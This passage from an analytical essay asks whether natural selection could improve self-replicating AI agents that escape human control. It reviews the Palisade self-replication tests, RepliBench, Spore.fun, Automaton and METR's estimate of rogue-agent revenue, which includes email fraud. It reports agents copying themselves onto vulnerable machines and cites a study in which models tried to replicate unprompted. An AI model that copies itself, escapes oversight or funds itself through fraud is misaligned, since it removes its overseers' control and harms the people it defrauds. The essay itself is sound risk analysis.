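They argue that unless control over reproduction is perfect, it will select most strongly for the ability to escape that control, much as antibiotics select for resistance. The antibiotic plate supports this, but the bacteria adapted only when the dose rose in manageable steps, and failed when it rose too far at once. If no existing variant can overcome a control, there are no survivors for selection to favour, although introducing a weaker version first could let variants adapt gradually.

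Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently, and cites decades of competition between computer viruses and the people defending against them. But Boudry and Friederich observe in their joint paper that most computer viruses replicate without any source of variation. People write the new versions, so the history of malware is better evidence about programmers and defenders than about how fast a self-replicating program would evolve.

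### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

Bacteria can get around a shortage of useful mutations by taking up genes from other lineages, including genes for antibiotic resistance. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with an AI that finds and incorporates existing code.

If agents exchanged instruction files in a similar way, an improvement could spread much faster. If every agent with a useful file gave it to one other agent per day, a thousand agents could have it in ten days. A file with a selection coefficient of 0.2 would take 69 generations to spread that far by inheritance alone.

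However, the agents would need some way to recognise a useful file. If each agent replaced its own file with one from a randomly chosen agent, good and bad files would be equally likely to spread. If agents added every file they received, useless or harmful files could spread as fast as helpful ones. Parasites in Tierra, for example, spread well by using other programs' resources. Exchange therefore helps most when agents can test a file before adopting it, which requires more feedback than survival provides.

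Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when improvements pass freely between lineages, because the lines of descent become tangled. They say the same happens when designers replace whole systems instead of making small changes. Both practices may make AI development less like Darwinian evolution, but they do not slow improvement. A company that copies a rival's best idea can improve its products without waiting for them to evolve.

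Feral animals also suggest that selection in an open environment would start from existing traits. A reader of Boudry's first essay pointed out that wolves are wild but not feral, because people never controlled their breeding. Feral dogs still have many of the traits that people bred into their ancestors, such as wagging tails and short jaws. An AI agent that escaped human control would similarly keep the abilities and habits its developers had given it, at least at first.

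Those abilities could greatly reduce what selection by survival has to add. An agent that can already write software does not have to evolve that skill, just as a feral dog does not have to evolve the ability to run. But the agent's training may not have prepared it to support itself without people. Boudry makes a related point about the virus that causes COVID-19, which came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals. AI systems have no such history, so even a highly capable agent might fail at ordinary tasks such as paying for its hosting.

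## Agents in open environments: what has been observed and what a generation costs

Selection can improve a population of agents outside the laboratory only if the agents copy themselves, pass on their differences to the copies and keep their computing paid for. Researchers have tested self-copying under controlled conditions. A few projects have given agents money and required them to earn more, which comes closer to evolution in an open environment.

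### Tests of whether agents can copy themselves

RepliBench (Black and colleagues, 2025) separately tests the skills needed for replication, such as obtaining resources and setting up a model on a new computer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 families of tasks, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so an agent that succeeds 7% of the time would reach 50% if attempts are independent.

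RepliBench scores each skill separately, so a high score does not show that an agent can complete the whole sequence. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), models could do many of the steps but not all of them in a row, and identity checks were a particular obstacle.

Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence for Palisade Research in May 2026. They told agents to install a working copy of a language model on computers that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts (33%) and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 9 of 47 (19%). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 cannot copy their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%.

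In one run, Qwen3.6-27B produced a chain of three copies, each starting the next, in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third. The computers differed from step to step, so the decline is not evidence that the copies had become worse. At those rates, an agent would need about 11 attempts to produce one copy at the second step and about 16 at the third.

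The test measured whether copies worked, not whether later copies were better than earlier ones. Each copy received the same weights, harness and instructions, but some details of their setup differed. Those differences might matter if copies passed them on for many generations, but three generations are too few to tell.

The success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic achieved this by developing new models, not by letting copies compete.

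The agents copied themselves because the researchers told them to. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations. But they cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and came under operational pressure.

### Fourteen agents on Spore.fun

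Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched Spore.fun in December 2024 as a contest in which AI agents had to attract money or shut down. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied the contest using the original agent's posts, blockchain records and two interviews with developers.

Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on X and used money from the token to rent computing. An agent could have children once the total market value of its token reached $500,000. If it did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, it was supposed to shut itself down. Token buyers therefore funded the experiment, and an agent's fitness depended on how much they would pay.

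The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. The third generation had six agents, the fourth had four and the fifth had one, which makes 14 agents in five generations. By 18 May 2025, only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

Children inherited settings from their parents, and the design included random changes to some of these settings, such as how often an agent posted. All the agents used the same language model. Adam and Eve had identical code, so inherited differences could not explain why their tokens fared differently.

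Adam and Eve came to behave differently as their memories filled with different conversations. When a developer proposed letting people add features to the agents' children, Adam refused and Eve welcomed the idea. Tong then set different rules for their descendants. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who held a parent's token could also vote on the traits of its children. Spore.fun was therefore partly a breeder scenario, even though its agents had to survive in a real market.

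The agents' main predators were trading bots that bought new tokens the moment they appeared, and these bots wiped out an early generation. The developers responded with a patch that spread an agent's money over several launches, and later with one that abandoned any launch where the early buying looked suspicious. Because programmers wrote these patches, any improvement in launch safety did not come from selection among inherited variants, though Hu and Rong describe the process as an evolutionary arms race.

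Public excitement also mattered more than anything the agents inherited. One developer recalled that money poured into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they went on sale, before either agent had much time to show any skill. X could limit or suspend the agents' accounts, and the developers could switch off any agent.

Thirteen births were too few to reveal a modest improvement. In the worked example, detecting a 20% survival advantage took about 3,800 copies of each variant. Spore.fun shows that software can copy itself for several generations using money from strangers, but it provides no evidence that later generations were better at anything.

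*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes an earlier project, a self-copying program that its developers ran in 2022 on a test network, outside real markets. They considered the trial a success and planned a version for the main Ethereum network, where it would have to earn real money.

### Automaton and agents with a deposit

In early 2026, Conway Research published Automaton, open-source software for agents that must pay for their own computing. COAI Research's *Position* quotes its description as "a continuously running, self-improving, self-replicating, sovereign AI agent". The software includes functions for starting child agents, recording lineages and changing its own code. An agent can switch to a cheaper mode when its credit runs low.

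The person who starts an agent can add money to its account, so an agent that keeps running may be running on its creator's money instead of its own earnings. To show that Automaton agents have evolved, someone would need to record how many ran, how many of their children had children, what those children inherited and who paid, and show that later generations did better under the same conditions. The published claims describe what the software can do and don't address any of these questions.

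*The Graveyard*, on the website build or die, lists 66 agents that stopped, most because their deposit ran out. An agent called gpthustle ran for 653 cycles and stopped in February 2026, when its plans still included using an email list it had begun to collect. In other cases, the user shut the agent down, once after only seven cycles.

An agent could last a long time without accomplishing much. Pool Test Bot spent 60 cycles writing the date to a file, reading it back and sleeping for five minutes. Another agent on the list, route-engine, was building a service when its user stopped it after 38 cycles. How long an agent lasted depended on its deposit, its running costs and its user's patience, as well as on what it could earn. The list leaves out agents that are still running, so it can't be used to calculate a survival rate.

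The agents left last messages, which could be more useful than the deaths. One wrote, "The emails were written somewhere. I just could not find them." A successor that received this message could look for the emails elsewhere.

### Malware as a possible precedent

Computer viruses and worms have copied themselves across open networks for decades, so they might be the best place to look for evolution by survival alone. To count as an example, a virus or worm would have to inherit a change that no programmer wrote or planned, and spread better because of it.

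As Boudry and Friederich noted, most computer viruses have no source of variation, and people write the new versions. Copying errors would rarely produce usable variation, because almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code.

An accidental change may have helped a virus spread in rare cases. But without a documented case, we cannot use the history of malware to estimate how fast selection improves viruses. That history mostly shows how quickly programmers respond to defenders.

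Agents built on language models could differ from ordinary malware because they can rewrite their own instructions without breaking them. In May 2026, a security expert named O'Reilly, commenting on the Palisade test, told Futurism in *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that he knew of no one who had released malware that copied itself with a locally run language model.

### The cost of waiting for selection

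Suppose that 1,000 agents each use $20 a day of inference, the computing that runs their language model, for a total of $20,000 a day. A change with a selection coefficient of s = 0.2 takes 69 generations to spread through this population. That would cost about $1.4 million if a generation lasts one day and $41 million if it lasts thirty. The number of agents, the price and the generation times are illustrative.

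These totals leave out the copies that fail. In the worked example, each agent makes ten copies and nine of them fail. If a failed copy runs for a tenth of a generation on average, the failures add 90% to the cost, bringing the totals to $2.6 million and $79 million.

The price depends mainly on the model and on how much of the time an agent works. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an operating cost of about $1 an hour for the MiniMax M2.5 model in some configurations, or $24 a day. Air and colleagues give similar prices for renting one A100, a data-centre chip that can run the smaller Qwen models, and higher prices for the two H100 chips that the larger model needs. The table applies these prices to 1,000 agents over 69 generations, again without failed copies.

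| Cost of one agent | One-day generations | Seven-day generations | Thirty-day generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 a day, for an agent that is mostly idle (assumed) | $140,000 | $970,000 | $4.1 million |
| $20 a day (assumed) | $1.4 million | $9.7 million | $41 million |
| One A100 at $1–2 an hour | $1.7–3.3 million | $12–23 million | $50–99 million |
| Two H100s at $5–8 an hour | $8.3–13 million | $58–93 million | $250–400 million |

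The figures in the last two rows are for agents that each rent their own chips. Agents that shared a server would pay less, perhaps much less if each used the model only occasionally.

Shorter generations also reduce the cost. Each copy in the Palisade test took 30 to 60 minutes. If 1,000 agents had one-hour generations at $1 an hour, 69 generations would take less than three days and cost $69,000. But with generations this short, selection would do little to favor an advantage that takes weeks to show, such as skill at finding customers.

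If the price starts at $20 a day and halves every year, the total cost for thirty-day generations is about $10 million instead of $41 million, but the wait is still 5.7 years.

A smaller population costs less, but useful changes take longer to appear in it. With 100 agents instead of 1,000, a change with s = 0.2 takes 46 generations to spread, which costs $92,000 if each generation lasts one day. If useful changes are as rare as in the worked example, one that lasts takes about 29 generations to appear with 1,000 agents and about 290 with 100. Either wait costs about $590,000 because both require the same number of surviving copies. Including both the wait and the spread, the process takes about 100 days and $2 million with 1,000 agents, or about 340 days and $680,000 with 100.

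A person who labelled the copies and counted the survivors could avoid much of this expense, because the comparison takes only one generation once the new variant is common. That generation would cost $20,000 if it lasted one day or $600,000 if it lasted thirty. Scored search can cost even less. The circle-packing runs cost less than $100, although improving a business in an open market is a much harder problem.

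### Agents that pay for the search themselves

A large bill matters less if the agents earn more than they spend. They then do not need a sponsor who is willing to wait, and revenue from their customers would cover the failed variants as well as the successful ones.

Qu and colleagues express the minimum requirement as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The costs on the right are for inference, outside tools, cloud computing, payment fees and failed attempts. Covering these costs is enough to keep one agent running, but a population also has to cover the cost of copies that fail. In the example where failed copies add 90% to costs, an agent that costs $20 a day has to earn about $38 a day.

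Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that there was still little evidence of agents supporting themselves for extended periods in realistic settings. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on freelance projects, in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. Newer models may do considerably better, but the test measures completed work rather than profit.

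One agent reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, enough to cover $20 a day of inference. But this is one week from one successful agent, and a thousand agents with the same idea would compete for the same readers.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, was less doubtful about revenue in its 2024 analysis of "rogue" agents (those that no person or organisation controls). According to the copy on the Longterm Wiki, METR initially expected such agents to struggle to earn enough to expand, but concluded that even fairly weak ones could earn significant amounts. For example, it calculated that a 5% share of one kind of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It found no decisive barrier to rogue agents growing to the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers.

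The illustrative population of 1,000 agents costs $7.3 million a year, so an income of $200 million would support 27 such populations. If METR is right about revenue, a lack of money would not stop selection from running for years. But its example estimates the value of a market share without showing that agents could obtain one. According to the wiki's summary, METR's researchers disagreed about how likely minimally capable agents were to reach a dangerous scale.

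Evidence since 2024 has strengthened the part of METR's case about copying more than the part about earning money. The Palisade test showed that models anyone can download can complete a chain of copies on rented hardware, at least against easy targets. The 2026 assessment by Qu and colleagues still describes a gap between completing tasks and making a steady profit.

### How income would change selection

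Income can make selection stronger, because a small rise in revenue can greatly increase the surplus left after costs. Suppose an agent costs $20 a day and earns $200 per job. If it finds a job on 11% of days, it earns $22 a day on average and keeps $2. If a change to its instructions raises that share to 12.1%, its revenue rises by only 10%, but its surplus more than doubles, to $4.20 a day.

If a new copy needs $200 to start, the original kind of agent can fund one every 100 days on average and the improved kind every 48 days. The agents would pay for the search themselves, but it would be slow. Ignoring bankruptcies, the improved kind would need about five years to grow from 1 in 1,000 agents to 999 in 1,000.

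Higher profits would speed up selection. If the original agents earned $60 a day and the improved ones $66, the same change would take a little under two years. However, agents with that much surplus could double their numbers every five days, which would make the population a thousand times larger in 50 days. It would probably run out of customers long before selection finished.

Luck would still determine most individual results. In the example with the smaller profits, the inherited difference accounts for about 1% of the variation in how many jobs agents find in a month, and chance accounts for the rest. That 1% is roughly nine times the inherited difference's share of the variation in survival in the earlier example. If every agent starts with $200 and owes $600 after thirty days, it needs at least two jobs to pay. About 14% of the original agents and 11% of the improved ones would find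 fewer than two.

Random account closures do not favour either kind of agent, so they do not change which one grows faster, but they can still destroy the population. Qu and colleagues note that a lineage persists only if it adds working copies faster than others take them down. In the example, if hosts closed the accounts of 1% of agents each day, the original kind would shrink and the improved kind would grow slowly. At 2% a day, both would die out.

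Closures are also unlikely to be independent of each other. If related agents share a hosting account, one suspension could shut down a whole family of improved agents for reasons unrelated to their improvement.

The improved agent's advantage can change with prices. If an agent's daily cost fell from $20 to $10, the original would have a surplus of $12 and the improved agent $14.20, so the improved agent could fund only 18% more copies instead of more than twice as many. If the cost rose to $25, both would lose money. Prices, customers and platform rules are unlikely to stay the same for five years, and Spore.fun's market changed within months.

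How agents divide their money also determines whether poor performance leads to death. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy has its own wallet, all copies share one wallet, or each copy keeps some money and passes part of its surplus to the developer. They expect the last two, which benefit the developer, to appear first. With a shared wallet, profitable agents can support unprofitable ones, so a bad variant may survive as long as a good one. The developer can also stop the whole population by withdrawing the money.
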